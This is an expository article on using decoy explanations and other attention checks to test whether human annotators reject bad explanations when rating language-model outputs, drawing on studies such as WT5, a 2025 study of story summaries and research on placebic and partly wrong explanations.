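# Decoy explanations as a check on annotators in human evaluation

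## How people rate explanations, and what a decoy tests

A decoy explanation is one that researchers know to be bad but show to people as if it were any other. Researchers use decoys in the human evaluation of explanations, a common method in work on language models in which a model answers a question and gives a reason, and people judge the reason. Automatic scores are a poor substitute because many of them count the words that a new explanation shares with one a person wrote earlier, and a good explanation may share few. So researchers use annotators, people paid to label or rate items. Many are crowdworkers, hired through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. If annotators approve whatever they are shown, their ratings don't measure the quality of the explanations, and researchers may not be able to tell from the ratings alone that this has happened.

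An item is one thing to judge, here usually an explanation together with the material it explains. An invented example starts with a short story:

> Ruth locks the bakery at six, then unlocks it again and sets two cups on the counter. At half past seven a bus stops outside. Nobody gets off. She washes both cups and goes home.

The annotator reads a story, then a claim about it, such as "Ruth was expecting someone", and an explanation, such as "She stayed after closing time and put out two cups." The annotator presses Yes or No to indicate whether the explanation supports the claim. This explanation is sound. A decoy for the same claim might be "She washed the cups afterwards, which shows that the bus was on time." It is about as long as the sound explanation and takes its words from the story. But washing the cups is no evidence that the bus was on time, and a punctual bus is no reason to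 think that Ruth was expecting anyone. The researchers know before the study starts that the right answer is No. The rejection rate is the share of answers to decoys that are No.

For *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected ratings on a form much like this one. They had trained a Google language model to give a label and then explain it, on four kinds of task: comparing two sentences, answering commonsense questions, telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and checking an answer against a passage. They put 100 examples from each dataset on Mechanical Turk, with five raters per example. Raters saw the input, the label and the explanation, and answered whether the explanation supported the label. For sentence pairs, they also answered whether the explanation merely restated the sentence. The examples went out in batches of ten, and each batch had one question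 whose answer the researchers knew. If a rater got that question wrong or left anything blank, the researchers discarded the batch and had it rated again.

The same raters also judged explanations that people had written for the datasets. They approved 99% of the explanations for film reviews but only 16% of those for commonsense questions. Many of the commonsense explanations were nonsense. For example, one question asked what you fill with ink to print, the answer was "printer", and the explanation was "health complications". The wide gap in approval is reassuring, but nobody had marked in advance which explanations were bad, so it can't be used to calculate how often the raters rejected bad ones.

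Other studies offer finer answers than Yes and No. In *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021), annotators first had to show that they could solve the underlying task, then chose among Yes, Weak-Yes, Weak-No and No. *COPA-SSE* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2022) asked for one to five stars. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) had workers compare two reasoning traces, the written steps by which a model reaches an answer, and rate each on scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used decoys in a study of story summaries, offered Important, Neutral and Wrong. A No is clearly a rejection, but researchers who use stars have to decide whether two out of five counts as one.

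### From several answers to one

Narang and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if at least three of the five raters approved it. Majority voting relies on raters' errors cancelling out. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) write in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* that it works well when most annotators are accurate and about equally so. When annotators share a bias, combining their answers can amplify it.

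A readiness to approve is such a bias, and it can greatly increase the majority's error rate. Suppose each of five raters independently approves one in five bad explanations by mistake. The majority then approves about 6% of bad explanations. If two of the five instead approve everything, a mistake by any one of the other three creates a majority, and the rate rises to about 49%.

Researchers usually also report how far the annotators agree. The plain percentage flatters them, because two people who both say Yes most of the time will often agree by luck. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, is

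κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the share of items on which two annotators agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups; Park and colleagues, with three workers on each of 100 pairs of traces, report 0.48 and call it moderate.

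When one annotator approves every explanation and the other rejects at least one, kappa is zero, however often they agree. If one approves all of 100 explanations and the other approves 90, they agree on 90, so A is 0.90. The first always says Yes and the second says Yes nine times in ten, so C is also 0.90 and kappa is zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 wherever one annotator used the dominant label throughout.

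A kappa of zero doesn't prove that the raters were careless, though. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters gave matching scores to all 14 models on one attribute, and the researchers still recorded a kappa of 0.00. When every score is the same, A and C are both 1, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Statisticians dispute whether this is a fault in kappa. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), one side objects to how kappa estimates chance agreement, and the other replies that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the things measured are nearly all alike. Both of the 2026 studies therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates.

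AC1 does not detect annotators who approve everything either. Two annotators who answer Yes a hundred times without reading agree perfectly and score 1, and so do two careful annotators who read a hundred good explanations and approve them all. To tell the pairs apart, researchers need some items on which Yes is the wrong answer.

Language models now do some of this rating, so human ratings are fewer and more important. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) checked model judges of software-failure explanations against 12 people's ratings of 24 items. The models matched people well on whether an explanation gave the cause, but less well on whether it was brief. Crowdworkers are not obviously a better standard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models and crowdworkers with human coders on texts from 14 papers. On Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement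 coefficient, the models averaged 0.329 and the crowdworkers 0.199.

### Why an annotator approves a bad explanation

Some annotators label text without reading it. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), which collected opinions on Brexit from Reddit posts, reports that several prolific workers labelled at random or by a fixed rule to get through more posts. All of them had passed the platform's usual filter, an approval rating of at least 98% over at least 1,000 tasks. The paper's explanation is that many employers hesitate to reject bad work because workers can retaliate on review sites.

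Other annotators read what they are shown but tend to approve it whatever its content, which is called acquiescence. *CoWriter* (2026) describes a likely case. One of 14 participants failed an instruction check in two questionnaires, giving the same wrong answer both times. But the same person had written structured prompts, given varied quality ratings and accurately recalled both writing systems afterwards. The researchers attributed the failures to acquiescence and kept the data. That explanation is plausible, but misreading the question twice would produce much the same result.

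An annotator can also read the explanation, think about it and be convinced. People do accept bad explanations, and a replacement may be persuaded just as easily. If this is common, the ratings measure how convincing the explanations are, and it is a mistake to report them as a measure of soundness. An annotator who doesn't read the explanation is a simpler problem, since the researchers can discard the work and hire someone else. But both kinds of annotator give the same wrong answer, Yes instead of No.

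### Which annotators each check can catch

An attention check is a question that tests whether an annotator is reading, often by giving a plain instruction. Park and colleagues included one in every task, such as "Select *Strongly disagree* for this item". They excluded submissions that failed the check or arrived implausibly fast, and reassigned the work. A worker who presses "agree" all the way down the page fails such a check. A worker who reads the items but agrees by habit will probably pass, because such a person readily follows instructions. A worker who is convinced by bad reasons also passes, because the check contains no reasons to evaluate.

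An attention check can miss careless raters if it tells them to give the answer they would have given anyway. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) describes a survey that told people to mark "strongly agree", which anyone who always agrees will do without reading. Another survey asked whether people agreed with the statement "I am not reading the questions in this survey", where agreeing is the wrong answer. Narang and colleagues used the weaker design, at least in part. They warned raters on their forms that some items would dictate an answer, and gave "Select Yes" as the example. A rater who pressed Yes throughout would have passed that check, even though the form was meant to find out which explanations deserved a Yes.

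A single instruction is a rough test even of whether someone is reading. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed a survey experiment with four such checks. Between 69% and 81% of respondents passed each check, and the correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47. Checks sometimes misclassify people, because a respondent can pass by luck without paying attention or misread the instruction despite being attentive.

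Brassard and colleagues repeated an item instead. Each worker rated five explanations and then rated the first one again. If the two ratings differed by more than one star, the researchers disregarded that worker's ratings. They allowed a one-star difference because seeing the other explanations might reasonably change someone's mind. This check misses any worker who gives everything five stars, and it catches a random clicker only about half the time, because two ratings picked at random from one to five stars fall within one star of each other in 13 cases out of 25.

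A gold question is an ordinary-looking item whose right answer the researchers already know. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), gold questions made up 2% of the comments that annotators labelled, and anyone who fell below the required agreement had to stop and retrain. Because a gold question looks like the rest of the work, the annotator has to do the task to answer it. It exposes an annotator who approves everything only if approval is the wrong answer. If the explanation about Ruth's two cups were a gold question, that annotator would get it right.

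A decoy is a gold question whose right answer is "reject". The table shows how different annotators would do on each check, assuming a Yes/No form except where stars or agreement scales apply.

| Check | Clicks at random | Always approves, unread | Reads, agrees by habit | Reads, finds bad reasons convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to disagree | often fails | fails | usually passes | passes |
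| Instruction to agree | often fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Repeated item | passes about half the time | passes | usually passes | usually passes |
| Gold question, right answer Yes | passes half the time | passes | passes | passes |
| Decoy | passes half the time | fails | usually fails | fails if this decoy convinces |

Of these checks, only the decoy is likely to catch an annotator who is swayed by persuasive explanations, and only if the decoy is somewhat persuasive. An annotator who rejects every explanation will pass the decoy check, which is a reason to also include gold questions with sound explanations.

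Another weakness of instructions is that following them is unlike rating explanations. A rater can obey "Select No" after glancing at one line. Judging the decoy about the bus requires remembering the story and deciding whether one event is a reason to believe another, and a rater can follow every instruction without attempting that. In their form for passages, Narang and colleagues practically encouraged this by telling raters not to read the whole passage, or they would never finish, and to search the page for what they needed. A rater who followed that advice would still have seen any instruction placed in the explanation line, and could have passed the check without knowing whether any explanation fitted its passage.

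In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), annotators labelled German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. Scattered among the comments were checks that told them to pick particular answers. The researchers excluded one annotator who passed these checks but barely agreed with the others on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively, with an average kappa of 0.13. The six who stayed all scored 100% on the checks in the main round, but their average kappa on the same question was 0.44. Some of that disagreement is surely honest, since the comments are short and often ambiguous, but the checks did not detect it.

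Far more people can fail a check when it resembles the work. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in short hotel advertisements. They placed two catch trials among the real items, using gold questions easy enough that anyone who tries should get them right. One advertised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the annotators passed, despite three pilot studies and a bonus for passing. Approving false text may not explain all of the failures, because many annotators made the opposite mistake and marked correct text as wrong.

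Two of the language models that Schmidtová and colleagues tried, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the same check. A crowdworker who pastes each item into a chatbot might therefore pass without reading any of them. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) guarded against this by forbidding the use of AI and flagging anyone who selected and copied the text of an item, in addition to including three instruction items in every 30 posts.

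## Three decoys in a 2025 study of story summaries

Subbiah and colleagues used decoys to check one part of a larger study on better ways to evaluate summaries of fiction. Researchers usually ask whether each claim in a summary is faithful, meaning that the story supports it, and expect a yes or a no. With fiction, careful readers often disagree. The paper's title, *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, refers to the film *Inception*, in which a spinning top will fall only if the hero is back in the real world. The film ends before the audience finds out whether it falls. If a summary describes the top as about to fall, some viewers will accept that and others will object, and both positions are reasonable.

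The researchers proposed measuring how unclear a claim is by having a language model rewrite it if it is disputable. A claim the model leaves alone counts as clear. Otherwise, the amount of change and the number of points in the model's explanation indicate how unclear the claim was. The explanations are useful only if they identify real problems, so the researchers asked annotators to judge them and used decoys to check the annotators' work.

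### What the annotators did

The stories came from *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), which collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit, most less than a page long, and used three language models to summarise each one. The 96 summaries contain 568 sentences, and the 2025 study treats each sentence as one claim. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite the claims, with instructions to change anything that might be subjective, making as few edits as possible, and to repeat the sentence unchanged if it was objective or only commented on the story.

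Suppose a summary of the story about Ruth's bakery included the sentence "Ruth waits for a friend, who misses the bus." A model might rewrite this as "Ruth sets out two cups, but nobody gets off the bus." Its explanation might be that there is no friend in the story and no sign that anyone missed a bus.

Three annotators worked on each claim. They read the story and a summary containing either the original claim or the rewrite, chosen at random, and judged whether that claim was faithful. Then they saw the other version and chose the better of the two. If they preferred the rewrite, they also evaluated its explanation, which a language model had split into separate points. They labeled a point WRONG if it was inaccurate about the story or the claim, IMPORTANT if it was accurate and mattered to their choice, and NEUTRAL if it was accurate but didn't affect their choice.

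An annotator who preferred the rewrite about Ruth because of the invented missed bus might mark that point IMPORTANT and the one about the friend NEUTRAL. If a third point were that Ruth never went back into the bakery, the right label would be WRONG. Only WRONG rejects a point, so an annotator who approves everything could use either of the other labels, and NEUTRAL is an easy choice for someone who doesn't want to recheck the story.

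The rewrites did well on the earlier questions. All three annotators agreed about faithfulness on 36% of the original claims and 57% of the rewrites. At least two of the three judged 20% of the originals and 89% of the rewrites faithful. Annotators preferred the rewrite 77% of the time. They answered these questions before they judged any explanation, so the decoys are a check only on the results for explanations.

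### Why these annotators needed checking

The annotators were freelancers hired through Upwork, and all had passed a pilot screening. The 2025 paper gives no details of the screening, but the 2024 paper prints the exercise that the researchers used then. Applicants read a very short story in which a man visits an old friend and talks about his wife's death. The last line reveals that he has been talking to his friend's headstone. Applicants then had to classify each of four summary sentences as consistent with the story, inconsistent with it or mere commentary. One sentence mentioned the man's promotion, which is not in the story. The researchers hired only people who classified all four correctly.

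An applicant who called every sentence consistent would have failed the exercise. But the exercise tests whether people can compare a sentence with a story, and someone who can do that might still accept whatever reason comes with a rewrite. If the 2025 screening was similar, the decoys were the study's only direct test of whether annotators could tell a good reason from a bad one.

The researchers had good reason to prefer Upwork to Mechanical Turk. In 2024 Subbiah and colleagues asked four workers from each platform to label every summary as faithful or unfaithful, and counted a summary as faithful if at least three of the four labeled it so. By that rule, the Mechanical Turk workers approved 97% of the summaries and the Upwork workers 64%. The Upwork figure was much closer to the 45% that the researchers approved when they did the same task themselves.

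A language model could also persuade annotators. In another experiment from 2024, GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies between a story and its summary and explained each one. The researchers instructed it to find some even if the summary was sound. Three new Upwork workers read these lists before labelling the summaries. They caught many errors that other annotators had missed, but also accepted some that weren't there. In one story a woman says that someone "cursed me to this life", and the summary describes her as a victim of the curse. GPT-4 listed this as an inconsistency and the workers agreed, apparently because the curse had technically been aimed at her father. Under the researchers' final labels, which combined three annotation methods, 36 summaries had no real error. The accuracy figures imply that the workers with GPT-4's lists called 15 of those unfaithful.

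A smaller trial gave a worse result. Four Upwork workers labelled 33 summaries without help and had a balanced accuracy of 74%, which is the average of their accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries. When four Upwork workers first read a critique of each summary by Claude, the figure was 49%, about the same as guessing at random. In one published critique, Claude identifies a real error but calls it minor and concludes that the summary is consistent overall, so a worker who trusted the conclusion would have given the wrong label. With only 33 summaries, the size of the drop is uncertain, but Subbiah and colleagues clearly had reason to wonder whether Upwork annotators would accept Claude's explanations too readily in the 2025 study.

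### The decoys and the results they support

Subbiah and colleagues describe the check in three sentences in an appendix. They included three decoys "that do not make sense", and the annotators marked them WRONG in five of six instances. The researchers concluded that "annotators are not just convinced by any explanation" and removed the decoy answers from the paper's results. Six answers are too few to estimate the rejection rate precisely.

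The table gives the results for the real explanations.

| Measure | Individual annotators | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of points marked IMPORTANT | 84.11% | 68.72% |
| Average share of points marked WRONG | 7.52% | 0.56% |
| Explanations with no point marked IMPORTANT | 5.29% | 24.39% |
| Explanations with no point marked WRONG | 87.83% | 98.78% |

To get the averages, the researchers worked out the share for each explanation and then averaged the shares, so that every explanation counts equally however many points it has:

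average share = (1 / n) × (k₁/m₁ + k₂/m₂ + … + kₙ/mₙ),

where n is the number of explanations, m is the number of points in an explanation and k is how many of those points received the label. In the individual column, each annotator's set of labels for an explanation counts separately. Suppose one explanation has a single point, marked IMPORTANT, and another has four points, one of them marked IMPORTANT. The average share is (100% + 25%) / 2, or 62.5%, although only two of the five points received that label.

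The researchers also counted explanations with no IMPORTANT point, or no WRONG one, because the model that split the explanations into points often listed the same point several times. Repetition can distort an average, but it doesn't change whether an explanation contains a bad point. For example, if an explanation has one bad point and one good point, and the good one is listed three times, the share of bad points falls from a half to a quarter.

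Annotators chose WRONG in most of their answers about the decoys but for fewer than one in ten points in the real explanations, so the low rate of WRONG is less likely to have come from an unwillingness to reject anything. The decoys provide less support for the figure of 84% IMPORTANT, because decoys of this kind can't reveal whether an annotator who recognises nonsense is still generous about which accurate points mattered.

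### The check on position

In the same appendix, the researchers report checking whether annotators favoured a claim because of where it appeared. Annotators might prefer the version in the summary because it looks official, or the alternate because it looks like a correction. They chose the version in the summary 57.1% of the time and the alternate 42.9%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .08), and the researchers concluded that position had not biased the choice.

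That conclusion is a little strong, because a gap of 14 percentage points is not trivial and a p-value of .08 is weak evidence that there is no preference. But the random placement protects the main result even if there was one. Subbiah and colleagues report only percentages, which match 91 claims, 47 with the rewrite in the summary and 44 with the original there. If those counts are right, annotators preferred the rewrite in 39 of the 47 cases where it was in the summary and in 31 of the 44 where it was the alternate. Position may have made some difference, but annotators preferred the rewrites by a wide margin in both positions.

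The position check could use every claim in the comparison, because each claim had to appear in one of two positions, while the decoy check had only the three explanations the researchers planted.

### What the paper leaves out

Subbiah and colleagues don't print the decoys. "Do not make sense" could describe a string of unrelated words, a false statement about the story, or a true statement that has nothing to do with the rewrite. These differ greatly in difficulty. WRONG might not be the best label for a true but irrelevant statement, since the annotators' instructions reserved it for inaccurate points. An annotator who marked such a decoy NEUTRAL would have been following the instructions.

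It is also unclear whether each decoy was a whole explanation or a single point within a real one. A single absurd point stands out among sensible ones, but an annotator who is skimming can miss it. If a decoy was a whole explanation with several points, the researchers must have had a rule for when it counted as marked WRONG, such as requiring that label on every point or on at least one, but they don't give it. They also don't report whether the one answer that wasn't WRONG was IMPORTANT, which would suggest that the decoy convinced the annotator, or NEUTRAL, which may only mean that the annotator didn't care.

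Three annotators judging three decoys should give nine answers, but the paper reports six without explaining the difference. Annotators may have judged an explanation only if they preferred the rewrite that went with it, so anyone who preferred the original claim would have skipped the question, even for a decoy. This is an inference, but the other figures are consistent with it. The percentages in the table match 82 explanations and 189 sets of labels from individual annotators, or about 2.3 sets per explanation instead of three. At that rate, three decoys would get about seven answers.

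If this is what happened, the people who judged each decoy had already decided that the rewrite was better, so they might have been readier than others to accept a reason for it. The same is true of the people who judged the real explanations, so the comparison between decoys and real explanations is fair. The six answers could have come from all three annotators or from only two. If only two answered, nobody knows how the third would have responded to a decoy, although that person's labels may still count in the results.

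By the same inference, some explanations would have had only one or two judges, and Subbiah and colleagues don't describe how they took a majority vote in those cases. If a label needed two votes, no point in an explanation with a single judge could be marked IMPORTANT or WRONG. That rule would lower both averages, and could account for part of the fall from 84% to 69% in the share marked IMPORTANT. It would also make 0.56% too low an estimate of how often the explanations were wrong. The individual figure of 7.52% doesn't have this problem, so it is a better measure of how often annotators objected to what Claude had written.

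## Which bad explanations people accept

In five answers out of six, annotators in the 2025 study of story summaries rejected explanations that made no sense, but some bad explanations are harder to notice. One explanation for the claim that Ruth was expecting someone, "She was expecting someone because she thought that somebody would come", only repeats the claim. Another, "She stayed after closing, put out two cups and kept looking at the clock", is specific and supports the claim well, but the story has no clock. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how people respond to empty reasons, random ones and plausible false ones.

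Few of these experiments had people judge whether an explanation was good. Some had people report how far they trusted the system that produced it, some had them report whether they believed the answer it supported, and some only recorded what people did. These measures can give different results. Someone who already believes a claim may find the reason for it weak and still believe the claim. People may also find an explanation clear but distrust the program behind it because the program is often wrong. Annotators judge the explanation itself, so experiments on trust or belief are only indirect evidence of how they will rate it.

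### Explanations that say nothing

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on empty reasons. The researchers approached 120 adults who were about to make copies in a university library and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard "because I'm in a rush", and a third group heard "because I have to make copies". The last reason gives the listener no information, since everyone at a copier has to make copies. Langer and colleagues called this "placebic" information, from "placebo".

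The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. The researchers counted the request as a small favour if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and as a large one if they had fewer. For small favours, 60% of people agreed to the bare request, 93% to the request with the empty reason and 94% to the request with the real one. For large favours, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script, agreeing to a small request if it comes with anything that looks like a reason, and that they start to think about the words when agreeing would inconvenience them.

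The experiment can't support the claim that any reason will do, though writers on persuasion often cite it as proof. The 60% and the 93% come from groups of 15, so the gap is five people. One of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts the gap at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. The theory also depends on the empty reason working better for small favours than for large ones, and he estimates that difference at 33 points with a standard error of 19. Over all 120 people, agreement was 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one.

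Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, used the same set-up with other reasons and got a different result. In a study of 82 people, fewer gave way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick". If the word "because" were enough, both reasons should have worked equally well. In two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, participants complied less with reasons within the speaker's control than with the wordings from 1978. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". This is hard to dispute, but it is a much weaker claim than the popular version.

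Letting a stranger go first is also different from thinking the stranger's reason is good. The part of the theory most relevant to annotation is about effort. An annotator can approve an explanation with one click, but checking it may mean rereading a story, so approval is more like a small favour than a large one. This is only an analogy, though, and there is little evidence for the original effect.

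In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate how satisfying they found explanations of psychological findings. The bad explanations were circular, giving the finding as its own cause. Some versions also mentioned brain areas or brain scans, which added nothing to the argument. People with no training in neuroscience could tell good explanations from circular ones, but they rated the circular ones higher when these mentioned the brain. Students on a neuroscience course reacted in much the same way, but experts did not. So people may judge a circular explanation less harshly when it uses technical language.

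Computer scientists have borrowed the word "placebic" for explanations of an AI system that contain no information about its reasons. Eiband and colleagues tried them in 2019 with a system that recommended healthy choices. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that people found the system more trustworthy when it gave a real explanation, and that an empty one had the same effect. The paper also describes other studies, whose results are mixed. In a study by Liu, empty explanations increased trust only if people thought they came from a human. Nourani and colleagues found that meaningful and meaningless highlighting had clearly different effects on confidence.

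Shymanski and colleagues ran their own experiment with 189 people from Prolific, in three groups of 63. Participants chose the age at which an imaginary person should start claiming a US state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group also got real explanations, for example that this person would live long and so should claim late to get larger monthly payments. Another group got empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run, which participants could already tell from seeing that 70 was the best answer. The third group got no explanations. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without help.

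People who had read real explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had read empty ones and 2.9 for those who had read none. The difference between real and empty explanations was statistically significant (p = .0025). But the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on satisfaction ratings alone to tell a useful explanation from an empty one.

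The result is less striking than it sounds because of how the questionnaire measured satisfaction. The satisfaction score was an average of three statements, two about enjoying the agent or the collaboration and only one that mentioned explanations. A separate set of statements asked whether the explanations had helped. The empty explanations scored slightly lower there, but the difference was not significant (p = .09), and the data couldn't establish that the two groups were equal either. Participants may therefore have partly noticed that the empty explanations were useless. They also rated explanations as more helpful when they had done well on the test (the correlation between test error and perceived helpfulness was −0.32), so some of the ratings may reflect how people felt about their own performance.

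"Does this explanation support the claim?" is a more specific question than "I enjoyed the AI agent", and should make it easier for annotators to spot an empty explanation. The wording still matters. "She was expecting someone because she thought that somebody would come" does not contradict the claim or the story, so an annotator could reasonably mark it as accurate unless the form also includes a question about repetition, as Narang and colleagues' form did for sentence pairs.

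### Random explanations

A random explanation usually contains something that doesn't fit, so people should find it easier to reject. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct test. Sixty players of *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs, explained their moves aloud. The researchers collected more than 2,000 of these explanations and trained a neural network to produce similar ones.

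Another 128 people then watched five short videos, each showing a single move with three explanations. The network had written one, three researchers had picked another as the best any player gave for that move, and the third was drawn at random from all the players' explanations. The random explanation is nearly the same as a mismatched decoy, which is a sound explanation taken from one item and attached to another that it does not fit.

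Participants used a five-point scale to rate whether each explanation gave them confidence in the frog's abilities, looked human, justified the move and helped them understand it. They rated the random explanations well below the network's on all four qualities, with a regression coefficient of 1.90 for the difference. Their comments show that many had compared the explanations with what was on the screen. One complained about a reference to "an object not present", and another wrote that the random explanation had nothing to do with the situation.

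Two features of the design probably made the random explanation easier to reject than it would be in a normal rating task. Participants saw it beside two explanations that fitted, and Ehsan and colleagues suspect that people rated the three relative to one another. Participants also had to explain their ratings in writing, which is hard to do without reading the explanations. An annotator who sees a decoy on its own, halfway through a batch, has no alternatives beside it and does not have to justify the rating.

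Explanations written by a network scored higher for looking human than the random explanations, even though people had spoken all of the random ones. Accurate ratings would have shown the opposite. Participants seem to have marked an explanation down for everything once they saw that it didn't fit. This is useful for decoys, because an annotator who notices the problem is likely to reject the explanation whatever the exact question. But it also means that a low score for one quality is weak evidence that the annotator was judging that quality.

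Many systems that classify text highlight words to show which ones influenced the result, but a reader can't easily tell whether the system used those words. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Highlighting words chosen by a standard explanation method raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Showing similar reviews raised it by 8 points (4 to 11), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10).

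The intervals overlap so much that real highlighting may have been little better than random highlighting. Part of the paper's theory helps to explain how random words could be of any use. Guo and colleagues prove that

R(text, prediction, explanation) = R(text, prediction),

where R is the best average score that an ideal reasoner could get from the information in brackets. The explanation adds nothing for such a reasoner because a program calculated it from the text and the prediction in the first place. Real people overlook things, so an explanation can help them by getting them to use what is already in front of them. Random highlighting might do that too, perhaps by making people read more slowly, although the reanalysis doesn't test this.

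Nobody in these results called the random highlighting good, but researchers who judged explanations only by whether they improved people's accuracy would have rated it fairly highly. They might have taken this as a sign that the highlighted words were the right ones.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured what people said about a system and what they did with its answers. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing a classifier's verdicts. Some participants also saw the four words that had most influenced each verdict highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting. The researchers used three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time, and had 286 usable responses, or about 32 for each combination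 of classifier and highlighting.

With the best classifier, people reported an average trust of 2.7 whether the highlighting was faithful or random, and 3.0 with no highlighting. But they were about twice as likely to adopt the classifier's mistakes with faithful highlighting as with random highlighting. When their own label was correct and the classifier's was wrong, they switched to the classifier's label 36% of the time with faithful highlighting, 17% with random highlighting and 6% with none.

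A classifier that is nearly always right gives each participant only about one chance to follow a wrong verdict, so those percentages are based on a handful of people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and say that the measure needs further validation. The pattern was also reversed for the classifier that was right 76% of the time. With that classifier, random highlighting lowered reported trust from 2.6 to 2.2, but people followed wrong verdicts about equally often with faithful (12%) and random (13%) highlighting. People seem to have noticed random highlighting more when the verdicts were also suspect. Neither classifier's results justify using reported trust as a substitute for observing what people do, or as a rating of the explanation.

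### Explanations that are partly right

In practice, many explanations are neither faithful nor random, but roughly correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied correctness by exact amounts. They showed 200 people with university degrees a series of jagged curves and told them that an AI sorted each curve into class A or class B. The class depended on a peak or valley in one short stretch of the curve. Because the rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, participants needed the explanation's highlighting to know where to look.

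For one group, the highlighting covered the deciding stretch exactly. For the others, the researchers slid it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. The highlighting looked equally convincing in every condition. Participants practised on 20 curves and saw the AI's answer after each, then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards the researchers asked them what pattern they thought the AI used.

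| Overlap with the deciding stretch | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse with 70% or 55% overlap than with a perfect explanation. The drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, presumably because scores were already close to the 50% that guessing would give. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Scores were 6.6 percentage points lower at 85%, with a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so a slightly wrong explanation might be harmless or might do appreciable damage.

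People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less. With a perfect explanation, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although their group predicted barely better than a coin toss and only two of its members could describe the pattern. Individual ratings were also a poor guide to how well someone predicted. Among people with perfect explanations, those who rated the explanations more highly tended to predict better, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43, but in the other groups most correlations were close to zero.

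Participants could tell that something was wrong only by comparing their predictions with the AI's answers during practice. Annotators who rate explanations can rarely make such a comparison. When the error in an explanation has no visible sign, a favourable rating may only mean that the annotator could not check it.

### Plausible arguments for poor answers

Language models can write a sensible-sounding argument for almost any answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured how much such arguments sway people on commonsense questions, which need no expertise. They took 100 questions from two standard test sets, CommonsenseQA and Social IQA, which covers social situations. They used the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. For each answer, they had GPT-4o write one argument that it was plausible and one that it wasn't.

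One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is the bedroom. The argument against this answer is that people in many households share bedrooms, which would make privacy difficult. This is a poor reason to doubt the answer, although it is true of some homes and sounds like a considered objection.

Five people from Prolific rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it and five with both, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The scale was 1 (impossible), 2 (technically possible), 3 (plausible), 4 (likely) and 5 (very likely). Palta and colleagues took the ratings without any argument from their earlier study. The first column of figures below comes from subtracting the changes they report.

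| Answers | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, right | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQA, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, right | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

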